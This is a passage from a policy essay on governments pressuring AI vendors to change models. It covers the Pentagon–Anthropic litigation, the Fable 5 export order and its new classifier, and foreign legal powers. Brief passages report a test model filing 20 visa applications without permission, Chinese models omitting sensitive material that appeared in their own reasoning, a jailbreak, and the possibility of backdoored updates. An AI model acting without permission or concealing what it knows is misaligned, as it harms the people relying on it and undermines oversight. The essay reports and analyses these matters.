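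The majority then applied the word to training. A developer that trains a model to refuse certain tasks is controlling how its product works. Anthropic acknowledged that it trains such restrictions into Claude, and the majority noted that they had stopped the model from doing things government users asked for. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract barred the use of Claude in an overseas military operation. In a passage quoted by MeriTalk, a government technology news site, Katsas wrote that because Anthropic was "willing and able to enforce contractual restrictions through model training", the Pentagon could reasonably worry that a "critical defense system" might "fail to engage". Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Katsas on the "deeply sobering prospect" of overly constrained models shutting down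 unexpectedly and military operations failing.

This reasoning is compatible with Lin's finding that Anthropic could not enforce its usage policy by technical means. Anthropic could not police a copy that the Pentagon was already running, but it could train the next model to refuse whatever the policy prohibited.

There was little evidence that it might do so. The clearest refusals in the California record occurred at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial Claude in 2025. Anthropic worked with its partners to fix the problem, and the record contained no sign that the agency was unhappy with the result. An Anthropic executive had asked a contractor about the military operation, and Amodei then told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

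Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that "otherwise manipulate" takes its meaning from the words before it, "sabotage" and "maliciously", and so covers only "intentionally subversive acts, carried out through deceptive means". If any control over a product's design were enough, Congress would have had little reason to list sabotage separately. The majority also had a textual argument, that Congress wrote "any person" and "manipulate" in 2018 when it could have reused the older law's narrower wording.

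Henderson was more persuasive about the consequences. As she described the majority's rule, a contractor must "[a]gree to the Secretary's demands or risk being designated a national security threat". The majority's definition of manipulation covers every developer, because they all train their models to do some things and not others. The National Law Review noted that ordinary software companies might also qualify as risks if they can send out updates or cut off customers who don't pay. The secretary must still find that an exclusion is necessary for national security and that no less intrusive measure is reasonably available. But the majority deferred heavily to Hegseth on both points, and accepted that he could prefer a "clean break" to reviewing the Pentagon's uses of Claude one by one.

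The difference between the statutes only partly explains the courts' different rulings. Katsas wrote that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions, but the two courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin found that it had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech, relying partly on Michael's complaint about the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" and on announcements that came a day after Amodei's public statement. The D.C. Circuit majority found that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, and noted that it had tolerated the company's public advocacy for years. The courts disagreed partly because they were reviewing different actions. Lin was reviewing the two social media announcements and the ban on commercial dealings, while the D.C. Circuit was reviewing only the FASCSA designation.

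### What remains in force

Lin's ruling protects Anthropic from the government-wide ban and the ban on commercial activity, but the D.C. Circuit's ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, which was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

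For a company that uses Claude and also sells to the Pentagon, it is unclear which uses are prohibited. The standard contract clause prohibits excluded products "as part of the performance of the contract". According to the National Law Review, this may or may not cover a personnel or accounting tool that supports the work indirectly, and some contractors will probably remove Anthropic's products entirely to be safe. Those contractors would be giving up a model that nobody had altered, because of a dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon.

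### The Pentagon as a worried customer

In his risk assessment, Michael described fears any customer of a hosted model might have. He wrote that Anthropic could "disable its technology" or change the model's behaviour during a military operation, that the model might "drift" as the company introduced new data, and that the Pentagon would be relying on "a black box controlled by a hostile party".

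The evidence contradicted him about models already running on the Pentagon's systems. Two Anthropic executives said in sworn statements that once the company supplies a model to the department or its main contractor, it cannot see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov includes a monitor that scores prompts for risk, but the monitor cannot intervene and Anthropic cannot read the scores. The company cannot patch a deployed model as it would ordinary software. It has to supply a complete replacement, which the department and outside cloud providers test before the department decides whether to use it.

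The government gradually gave up the claim. On 17 March Michael declared it "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter or switch off Claude before or during an operation. In a second declaration a week later, he discussed only the risk from future updates. Government lawyers wrote in a later filing that real-time access to a deployed model "is not DoW's true concern". The government also abandoned the claim in the Washington case, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's analysis, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

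Lin accepted the executives' account because nobody disputed it, and no neutral expert inspected the systems. But the Pentagon runs those systems and had good reason to contest the account if it was wrong, so the evidence is fairly strong, though it applies only to copies installed on national security systems. The Pentagon was much better protected than most customers, such as the insurer, whose model runs on machines its vendor controls.

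The government's remaining fear was that Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version, with a hidden fault that the tests would miss. Betley and colleagues' trigger experiment showed that this is technically possible. Lin replied that the government had no evidence that Anthropic would do this, and had not shown that its own tests were inadequate. She added that many other technology suppliers could slip something into an update if they wanted to. The D.C. Circuit majority considered it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could supply updates.

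Customers planning for the future should ask the majority's question of what a vendor could do, because their contracts and tests have to work even if a vendor's intentions change. But that is a weak reason for penalising one company, because every company that trains a model could do much the same.

### Federal purchasing rules on "woke AI"

Most purchasing conditions are much less forceful. President Trump's order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, directs agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. One is "truth-seeking", which means answering factual questions accurately and admitting uncertainty. The other is "ideological neutrality", which means that developers should not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for those judgments or can readily find out about them.

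In its implementing memorandum of December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to put the principles into their contracts for language models and to collect documents from vendors, such as usage policies and descriptions of how a model works. Agencies should also give users a way to report answers that break the principles. Under the order, a vendor can address a neutrality concern by disclosing its hidden instructions or specifications, so it may not need to change the model. If a vendor breaks the terms and fails to correct the problem, the agency can end the contract and charge the vendor for removing the model.

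That charge goes slightly beyond a lost sale, but the vendor accepts it in advance by signing and can avoid it by selling to somebody else. A vendor that changes its model to meet these terms is therefore still making its own choice.

The conclusion holds only while the government acts as a buyer. Hegseth's "any lawful use" memorandum also began as a purchasing condition, but it became compulsion about six weeks later, when he threatened to designate Anthropic for refusing it. The D.C. Circuit's reading of "manipulate" might let officials do the same with the neutrality terms, since a developer that trains a viewpoint into a model is also controlling its design. They would still have to show a national security risk, which would be difficult if the product were a chatbot that answers questions about benefits. If they threatened a designation anyway, a vendor that altered its model in response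 would have made a compelled modification, whether or not the designation would have survived in court.

### A mandatory demand with no stated penalty

In October 2026 the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, required AI companies to report security incidents involving their models and to remedy them. The task force called this a national security obligation and not a voluntary step, according to Axios reporting summarised by Aydogan (2026) in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. The task force's statement named no penalty or means of enforcement.

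The demand came after Anthropic told the State Department that a model it was testing had submitted 20 visa applications through a public web form, one in May and 19 in August. The department processed none of them, and Anthropic said the activity had stopped.

Remedying an incident like this could mean retraining the model or adding a classifier, either of which would change what customers receive, or it could mean fixing the test environment, which would not affect them. As announced, the demand doesn't meet the condition about penalties, because it calls the remedy mandatory without threatening companies that fail to carry it out. A vendor might still reasonably infer a threat from what happened to Anthropic in February. To establish that, an outsider would need evidence such as a private warning from an official or an internal message explaining why the vendor acted.

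The vendor's own motives make it harder still to tell whether government pressure caused a change. A company whose model has been filing visa applications without permission would want to stop it whatever the White House said, so a fix made the next day would reveal little about its cause. A sensible fix can still disrupt a customer's work. A classifier that blocks unauthorized government filings might also block a law firm from using the model to file applications with its clients' consent.

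## An access order that ended in a changed model

The task force's demand in October carried no stated penalty. Four months earlier, the Commerce Department had sent Anthropic an order backed by criminal penalties, but that order concerned who could use Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, not how the models should behave. Anthropic took both models offline on 12 June 2026. Fable 5 returned on 1 July under the same name, with a new classifier that interrupted more of its customers' ordinary coding work.

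### From release to shutdown

Officials were uneasy before Fable 5 came out. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) describes a quarrel over an earlier Mythos model, which Anthropic was sharing with selected organisations to help them find and fix flaws in their own software. The administration approved a list of 111 organisations. Anthropic later told officials that it had added about 50 more. One was reportedly a South Korean telecoms company that the administration suspected of ties to China. A source close to Anthropic said it quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. The National Security Agency was already pushing for emergency export controls.

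Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June and says the government had explicitly approved the release. Two days later, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon researchers had found a jailbreak, a way to bypass a model's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

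The two sides disagree about what happened next. An administration official told Axios that officials spent hours early on 12 June trying to persuade Anthropic to pull the model. A source at the company said that a call at 1 p.m. gave it 90 minutes to take both models down, with no details of the threat. Tom's Hardware reported that David Sacks, a Trump adviser and former White House AI czar, said officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company never refused to fix anything (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

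At 5:21 p.m., Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before supplying either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person", wherever located. The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) quotes Lutnick's threat of "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company disobeyed.

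The order also covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. The order allowed US citizens and permanent residents to keep using the models, so the company would have had to distinguish permanent residents from people on work visas. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time and that the order took effect immediately. Anthropic therefore suspended both models for everyone, and users lost access by about 10 p.m. Its other models stayed available.

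### The security case

Anthropic says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than all but the most skilled human experts. Because Fable 5 runs on the same weights, only its safeguards kept those abilities from the public. If those safeguards failed, a foreign intelligence service could use the model through an ordinary account. In the letter, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would get hold of the models. Semafor's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* also reports concern about distillation, in which a rival trains its own model on another model's answers.

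Officials also distrusted the company's response. They told Fox Business that Anthropic had shown "recklessness" and had known this release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI security. One official told Axios that the government left other vendors alone because no other model surpassed the bar Mythos had set.

Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had not unlocked those abilities. In Amazon's report, Fable 5 had found several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, written code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that several less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and had read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation, thought the government's reaction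 was "way out of line" with the report's contents. *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, by Bracy, describes an open letter in which nearly 80 security executives and experts asked the government to lift the restrictions. They called Anthropic's models good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good".

The company's comparison is good evidence about what Amazon's researchers obtained, but weaker evidence that no one else would get further. Anthropic expects that people will eventually find jailbreaks that open up a wide range of dangerous abilities. The government published no evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export-control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, told Congress in July that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said that such assessments were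 the job of the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If that account is fair, it is hard to see why the old safeguards justified a worldwide ban.

### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which the Bureau of Industry and Security sends to tell a single company that it needs a licence for a particular kind of transaction. An agency normally publishes a draft of a new rule and invites comments, but this kind of letter binds the company at once and can stay confidential. Rozenshtein (2026) notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the bureau had already used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told Congress that other departments don't necessarily review the letters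 as they do licence applications.

Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies the two legal grounds in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. A regulation under the same Act lets the bureau require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to military intelligence in certain countries.

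Both grounds require an export. Under the regulations, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States is a "deemed export" to that person's home country, which is how the order could cover a foreign engineer in San Francisco. This rule fits model weights well, since anyone who holds them can run the model. But customers who send prompts never receive the weights. In 2009, 2011 and 2014 the bureau advised that using cloud software remotely was not an export if no technology or source code was transferred. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which would have been unnecessary if the bureau already had that power.

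The government could reply that access amounts to release because a rival can distil a model from its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* objects that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though skilled engineers can laboriously reconstruct the source code from it. The government could also argue that some answers are themselves controlled technology, if they contain information needed to build hacking tools. This argument is better, but it supports a control on particular answers, while Lutnick's letter covered the models as a whole. To defend the wider ban, the government would have to show that Anthropic's filters could not be trusted to stop the dangerous answers.

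The letter's geographic scope is a separate weakness. The regulation on military intelligence names particular countries, but Lutnick applied the licence requirement to every foreigner, including citizens of US allies.

Rozenshtein called the legal authority plausible but doubted that remote use of a model is an export. Charlie Bullock of the research group LawAI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground". In an 18 June letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), two Democratic and two Republican House members asked Lutnick whether the department had followed the 2018 Act's consultation and public notice process. They also asked whether officials had first given the developer a chance to fix the problem. Anthropic negotiated instead of going to court, and the government withdrew the control after 18 days.

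### The terms of the return

Anthropic's technical staff met officials at the Commerce Department on 15 June. According to press accounts from that week, the government insisted on safeguards that nobody could bypass. No vendor knows how to build such safeguards.

Lutnick relented in two steps. On 26 June he lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. He wrote that appropriate safeguards were in place and reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Fable 5 remained restricted.

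A letter of 30 June removed the requirement for both models. Reuters' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick on what Anthropic had agreed to do:

- detect and address security risks in the models proactively;
- work with the government on "protocols and standards and releases" for Mythos, Fable and future models;
- inform the government of any malicious activity.

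Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic failed to meet these commitments or if circumstances changed, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). No published account of the letter mentions a classifier. In a post on X that day, quoted in *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026), Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

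Anthropic announced the classifier, also on 30 June. It said it had trained the classifier "working closely with the government" to block the behaviour in Amazon's report. The classifier blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, and in the rest the model may give too little information to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user gets a notice. Anthropic also said that the classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging, and that it would try to reduce these errors.

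The 99% figure measures the safeguards' performance against only one technique. Customers would find it more useful to know how many harmless requests the new classifier catches, but Anthropic did not publish that number.

### What customers experienced

For nearly three weeks, customers had no access to Fable 5. Legion, a litigation technology company with staff in Canada, sued the government on 23 June (The Star, *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model*, 2026). It argued that the order exceeded the government's legal powers and said that its Canadian teams' loss of access had significantly affected its business.

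Some customers may not have known they depended on Fable 5. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), advised companies to search their systems for references to it, including model names that point to the newest version and rules that switch to a substitute when a model fails. The firm also warned that a managed service or another platform might keep routing requests to a suspended model. It recommended recording when access stopped and which model replaced it, and checking whether the substitute needed validation before anyone relied on it.

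Customers of cloud resellers waited longest. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 on its own API and apps, but promised only to restore access through Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds "as quickly as possible". Those customers got the model back soon afterwards, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article. In the meantime, a company's access could have depended on which seller it had bought the model from.

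Within days of Fable 5's return, some users reported that it had got worse, with more restrictions on coding and refusals to answer basic biology questions. The coding complaints match what Anthropic had admitted, though nobody published a measurement of the change. The biology complaints are harder to connect with the new classifier, which Anthropic described as a cybersecurity measure. Fable 5 had blocked some biology requests since its release, and users who had only three days with the original may not have run into those blocks before.

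Our insurer would probably have seen no difference in its claim letters, but Opus 4.8 might have answered some of its programmers' debugging questions. Because only a classifier had changed, Anthropic did not have to rename Fable 5.

Another nationality ban might not shut everyone out. Mondaq (2026) noted that during the suspension, Anthropic changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic used those data to enforce a similar order, a customer's American staff could keep access to the model while their foreign colleagues lost it.

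### Whether the new classifier was compelled

The classifier changed Fable 5's behaviour, whereas the shutdown only withdrew the model. Customers such as Legion were relying on it, even if most had used it only briefly. It is still disputed whether a public authority demanded the change under threat of a penalty, and whether Anthropic made it for that reason.

On paper, the government did not make Anthropic change the model. The letter of 12 June required a licence but prescribed no safeguard, and the commitments quoted from the letter of 30 June are general. Anthropic also had its own reasons to act. It sets its classifiers to block many requests that are probably harmless, to leave a margin of safety, and Amazon's researchers had found a gap in that margin. Amazon had told both Anthropic and the government about the gap, so Anthropic might have closed it without the government's involvement.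 Counting every repair made during a dispute with the government as compelled would include a lot of routine maintenance.

The evidence on the other side comes mostly from the government. Whatever officials said on the telephone on 12 June, by the next day Sacks had said publicly that they wanted the jailbreak fixed and that the control should end once Anthropic had patched it. That was a demand to change the model, and Anthropic would remain without its best product if it refused. Anthropic then built the classifier with the government's involvement, a Commerce Department body tested it, and the control ended on the day the company announced the classifier. A source familiar with the government's thinking told Axios that the order would never have happened if Anthropic had "moved to fix or pause access".

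Anthropic's opinion of the jailbreak also suggests that pressure influenced the change. On 12 June, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) described the findings the company had seen as harmless or minor. Eighteen days later, the company accepted more false alarms for paying customers to block the technique. A vendor under no pressure could have taken longer to train a more precise classifier.

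The stronger case is that this was a compelled modification. The government demanded the result, though it didn't choose the classifier, and the definition covers a change at any layer of the served model. The option of withdrawing Fable 5 did not make the fix voluntary, because withdrawal was the loss Anthropic was trying to end. The conclusion would be weaker if internal records showed that Anthropic had begun training the same classifier before officials called on 12 June. It applies only to Fable 5, because Anthropic announced no new classifier for Mythos 5. Mythos 5 customers lost access, and those on the approved list got it back.

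### Pressure before release

Ten days before the directive, President Trump signed an executive order on AI security that set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release. Developers may give the government access for up to 30 days beforehand and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" who get the model early. The order expressly creates no mandatory licensing. But Kessler warned at the July hearing that the bureau has "tools at our disposal" to restrict the models of companies that skip the review, which puts pressure on developers to take part.

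OpenAI's GPT-5.6 went through a similar process in late June. The company showed the government what the new models could do and, at the government's request, released them first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. The wider release followed in July. OpenAI called this a short-term step and said it should not become the default. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, supported extensive safety testing but objected to "the government picking the customers". *Fable's Return and Fallout* describes the limited release as government-mandated, whereas OpenAI said the government had requested it. Neither account mentions a change to the models' behaviour.

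Anthropic has since promised government testers early access to its most capable models and their safeguards. If the testers want a stricter classifier, the company can add it before the model goes on sale. Even if the government explicitly threatened the company, this would not count as a compelled modification, because no customer would be relying on the model yet. Customers would also have no earlier version to compare it with, so they could not measure the effect of the government's request.

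## Powers in other countries, and orders kept secret

Anthropic published a statement about the US export directive on the day it arrived, but in Britain a company that receives certain government orders must not reveal that they exist. Customers whose vendor answers to a foreign government therefore need to know whether the law there lets the state require a change in a model's behaviour, who decides, whether the vendor can contest the decision, and whether it may tell its customers.

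| Power | Can it change a model's behaviour? | Who decides | Can the vendor contest it? | May the vendor tell customers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China's 2023 generative AI measures | Yes | The vendor at first, then regulators | Only under general administrative law | The measures do not forbid it |
| Article 93 of the EU AI Act | Yes, to reduce a systemic risk | The European Commission | Yes, in a hearing and then in the EU courts | Article 93 does not forbid it |
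| British technical capability notice | Mainly changes that help the state obtain data | The Home Secretary, with a judge's approval | Yes, in a government review and then a tribunal | Only with the Home Secretary's permission |
| British national security notice | Possibly | The Home Secretary, with a judge's approval | Yes, in a government review | Only with the Home Secretary's permission |
| Australian technical capability notice | Possibly, but not by creating a "systemic weakness" | A minister, with a second minister's approval | To a limited extent | Generally not, and disclosure can be a crime |

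China and the EU wrote their rules specifically for AI. The British and Australian powers come from surveillance laws that predate today's chatbots, and how far those powers apply to AI vendors is unsettled.

### China's duty to correct a model

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023) cover services that generate text, images, audio or video for the public in mainland China, including those sold through an API. Vendors must "uphold the Core Socialist Values" and keep out content that, among other things, incites subversion, harms the nation's image or undermines national unity.

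Article 14 mentions retraining but does not give officials the power to order it. When a vendor itself discovers illegal content, it must stop the output, correct the problem through measures "such as model optimization training", and report to the authorities. Under Article 21, where no other law sets a penalty, regulators can warn a vendor or order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the vendor refuses, or the case is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. The vendor can choose how to correct the problem, so a new filter might satisfy regulators as well as retraining would.

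Seven government bodies issued the measures, and supervision is divided among departments responsible for the internet, education, policing, broadcasting and other fields. The measures contain no appeal procedure. Their secrecy duty applies to the people who inspect a vendor, who must protect any state or commercial secrets they learn. The vendor has no duty to tell customers about a correction, but it may do so unless another law, such as the one on state secrets, prevents it.

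These rules cover services for the public in mainland China, so they would not apply to a European insurer that bought access to a Chinese model. The insurer could still receive a corrected model if the vendor served the same weights everywhere. If a foreign vendor's service breaks the rules, Article 20 provides for "technical measures", which could mean blocking the service.

Enforcement may be uneven. CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, translated China's national safety standard for generative AI as *Cybersecurity Technology*. The translators thought it unclear how enforceable the stricter requirements were, given fierce competition and how quickly Chinese companies release models.

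### What political refusals can prove

In *Political Censorship in Large Language Models Originating from China*, Pan and Xu (2026) asked Chinese and American models 145 questions about Chinese politics and repeated the test 100 times. DeepSeek's model refused 36% of the questions and Baidu's Ernie Bot refused 32%, while the GPT and Llama models refused fewer than 3%. When the Chinese models answered, their replies tended to be shorter and less accurate.

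The gap narrowed on less sensitive questions, so the Chinese models were not simply worse at answering. It also persisted in English, where the training data would have included many uncensored sources. Censored training text is therefore less likely to explain the whole gap, although a model can carry what it learned in one language over to another.

In *Information Suppression in Large Language Models*, Qiu, Zhou and Ferrara (2025) gave DeepSeek 646 politically sensitive prompts and compared its final answers with the reasoning it wrote out beforehand. The answers often omitted or softened sensitive material that had appeared in the reasoning. The omitted material included references to government accountability and civic mobilisation.

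In those cases the model left out information it had, but that doesn't establish that a legal duty was the cause. A developer might have trained the model to avoid these subjects to comply with the measures, or out of a general caution that went beyond what the law required. The model could also have learned to avoid them from examples of other people's evasive writing.

Neither study can separate these explanations, because both compare finished models. To isolate the effect of a legal demand, researchers would need the same model from before and after the demand, or the developer's internal records. The results are more useful for choosing a model than for proving that a government forced a change, because they show customers which subjects to check. Refusals may not be the only problem, since other researchers have linked political words in a prompt to insecure code.

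### The European Commission's power to request changes

Article 93 of the European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission request that companies providing general-purpose models take steps to comply with their ordinary duties under the Act, such as documentation. If an official evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk across the EU, the Commission can ask them to reduce that risk. It can also ask them to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. The power has applied since 2 August 2026.

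A systemic risk is one that comes from the abilities of the most powerful models and could significantly affect the EU market. A vendor asked to reduce such a risk could easily respond by adding a classifier or doing more safety training. Although Article 93 uses the word "request", the Commission can fine a vendor that doesn't comply up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A vendor that changed a model already in use in response to such a request would therefore have made a compelled modification.

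Before making a request, the Commission's AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the vendor. If the vendor offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that commitment binding and close the matter. Anthropic got Fable 5 back on sale in a similar way, but the Commission would follow a published procedure. In the recitals to the Act, the European Union (2024) also promises vendors the procedural rights in its general product-safety enforcement rules, including a statement of the grounds for a measure and normally a chance to respond before it takes effect.

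The evaluation requirement would make it hard to use the mitigation power for political favours. The Commission could not ask for more favourable answers about its own policies without explaining how the existing answers created a systemic risk. It would have more discretion in areas such as cyberattacks or biological weapons, where a reasonable precaution might also stop some legitimate work. Article 93 neither prevents a vendor from explaining such a change to its customers nor requires it to.

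### The Grok demands of January 2026

Governments can also get a model changed quickly by making public threats under laws that were not written for AI. In early January 2026, users of the social network X were using xAI's chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of real people, including children. On 2 January, India's IT ministry gave X 72 hours to report on the action it had taken. The ministry also demanded a review of Grok, including how it processed prompts, generated output and applied its safeguards. If X did not comply, it risked losing legal immunity for what users posted.

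Indonesia and Malaysia soon blocked Grok temporarily, and the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation under a law that allows fines of up to 10% of a company's worldwide revenue. X first limited Grok's image generation on the network to paying subscribers. On 14 January it announced that it would no longer let anyone use Grok on X to edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing. It said it would block the generation of such images only where they were illegal.

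The demands and penalties were explicit, and the product changed within two weeks. It is much harder to say which government caused the change, or whether X, which also faced public outrage, would have made it anyway.

The change would have inconvenienced businesses with a legitimate use, such as a swimwear shop editing photos of consenting models. But the shop could easily have learned why its edits were blocked, because the company had announced the restriction and the dispute was in the news. X made the editing restriction global, so it would have affected the shop wherever it was based.

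### A ChatGPT for the UAE government

A government that wants different answers may prefer to negotiate for its own version of a model. *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that OpenAI was working with G42 to develop a ChatGPT for the government of the United Arab Emirates. G42 is an AI conglomerate whose chairman is the country's national security adviser and the president's brother. The version would be fluent in the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

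OpenAI would adapt an existing model through further training because building one from scratch would cost too much. It would also keep offering the global version in the UAE. That version would tell users that a restriction applied when Emirati law prohibited an answer.

On the day the report appeared, OpenAI published limits on this kind of adaptation, which it calls localisation. *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) says that localisation may affect language or tone but cannot change "the substance or balance of facts presented". If the law requires it to leave something out, OpenAI promises to tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why. It also promises to identify anything it adds.

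A chatbot that followed the monarchy's political line would be hard to reconcile with the promise about balance. But OpenAI made these commitments for products it provides directly to consumers, which may not include a version for government use. Its "red-line principles" apply to every deployment and prohibit uses such as persecution, mass surveillance and manipulation, but a mild slant in answers about Emirati politics might not violate them. OpenAI also says in the post that the rules in the Model Spec, its public account of how its models should behave, apply everywhere, so it is unclear how much freedom the company has left itself.

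The same uncertainty affects our insurer, which buys access through the API and is not a consumer. If the law required something to be left out of a draft letter to a claimant, the insurer can't assume that OpenAI would mark the omission. Even if OpenAI did, the insurer's software might remove the notice before anyone read it.

As Albergotti described the plan, the UAE government would get a version it had asked for, so the change would not be compelled. The details were unsettled, and the claim about the political line comes from one unnamed person.

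### What British notices can require

The press reported the UAE plan while it was still under discussion. British law makes such openness much less likely. Under the UK's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a telecommunications operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to assist with surveillance. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees these powers, must approve it. A notice can require a company to remove encryption it has applied. The Home Secretary can also give notices to companies outside Britain. A recent amendment allows a notice to be used to secure another operator's ability to assist, so the Home Secretary could give a cloud company a notice about a service that someone else provides.

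Even with a notice in place, the authorities need a warrant or similar authorisation to obtain data, as Computer Weekly's *Apple’s appeal to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal over the UK’s encryption ‘backdoor’* explains. A notice to an AI vendor would most naturally concern prompts and stored conversations. Abdalla notes that what a government can obtain from an AI company depends partly on what data the company keeps and whether it can link that data to a user. A notice could take some of those design choices away from the vendor.

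The insurer's draft letters would stay the same, although outsiders might now be able to read them, so this would not be a compelled modification. An AI agent with access to a customer's email and files might be an exception, because its behaviour would change if the vendor had to make it secretly copy documents for the authorities. The Act allows notices in support of warrants for interfering with equipment, but a notice for that purpose alone would not be enforceable against a company abroad.

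A national security notice would be better suited to changing a model's answers. The UK Parliament's *Part 9 Miscellaneous and general provisions* lets the Home Secretary order an operator in Britain to take any specified steps that the Home Secretary considers necessary for national security. The steps need not involve data, so on the wording alone they could include blocking a topic or giving one customer a weaker model. A Judicial Commissioner must approve this notice too, and its main purpose cannot be something that requires a warrant. The Act treats conduct the notice requires as "lawful for all purposes", so a customer would probably find it hard to sue the vendor for breaking a promise about a pinned version.

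### Whether AI vendors are telecommunications operators

Both kinds of notice can apply to a vendor only if it is a telecommunications operator. The Act's definition includes services that help people create, manage or store communications sent over a network. A "communication" can be text, images or data of any description. The UK Government's *Notices regime code of practice (accessible)* (2025) calls the definitions "intentionally broad" and says they cover cloud-based services. Under the code, an app or website provider is an operator only so far as it provides a telecommunications service. For example, an online marketplace might count because of its messaging feature.

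The definition does not mention AI. A chatbot that stores conversations looks much like a cloud service, but the case for applying the definition is weaker for an API that receives a prompt, returns an answer and keeps nothing. The vendor could argue that it sells computation, not communication. The government could reply that the customer creates a communication with the model's help and sends it over a network. Apple's dispute may not settle the question, because it concerns stored customer data, which the code already covers.

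The Act therefore probably covers some of what AI vendors do, but it is unsettled whether it covers generating an answer. For a national security notice, the government would also have to show that the vendor is "in the United Kingdom". A US company with a London office might dispute that if its models run outside the UK.

A vendor that receives either notice can refer it back to the Home Secretary for review. During the review, the vendor need not comply, but it must not change its services in a way that would reduce its ability to assist. The Home Secretary must consult a technical board and a Judicial Commissioner, and needs the Investigatory Powers Commissioner's approval to confirm or vary the notice. The vendor can then go to the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance. A notice expires after two years unless the Home Secretary renews it or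 adds further requirements.

The government can also require companies that have assisted with surveillance to warn it before they make certain changes to their services. This order, called a notification notice, doesn't need a Judicial Commissioner's approval, and the company must also keep it secret. If the rules applied to an AI vendor, the Home Office could learn about a planned change before the vendor's customers did.

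### Apple's secret notice

The FBI and Apple argued in public in 2016 over the FBI's attempt to make Apple unlock a phone, but the order Britain reportedly gave Apple came to light through a leak. In February 2025, The Washington Post reported that the Home Secretary had ordered Apple to provide access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting for iCloud, Apple's online storage service. With the setting on, Apple cannot read a user's backups, photos or notes.

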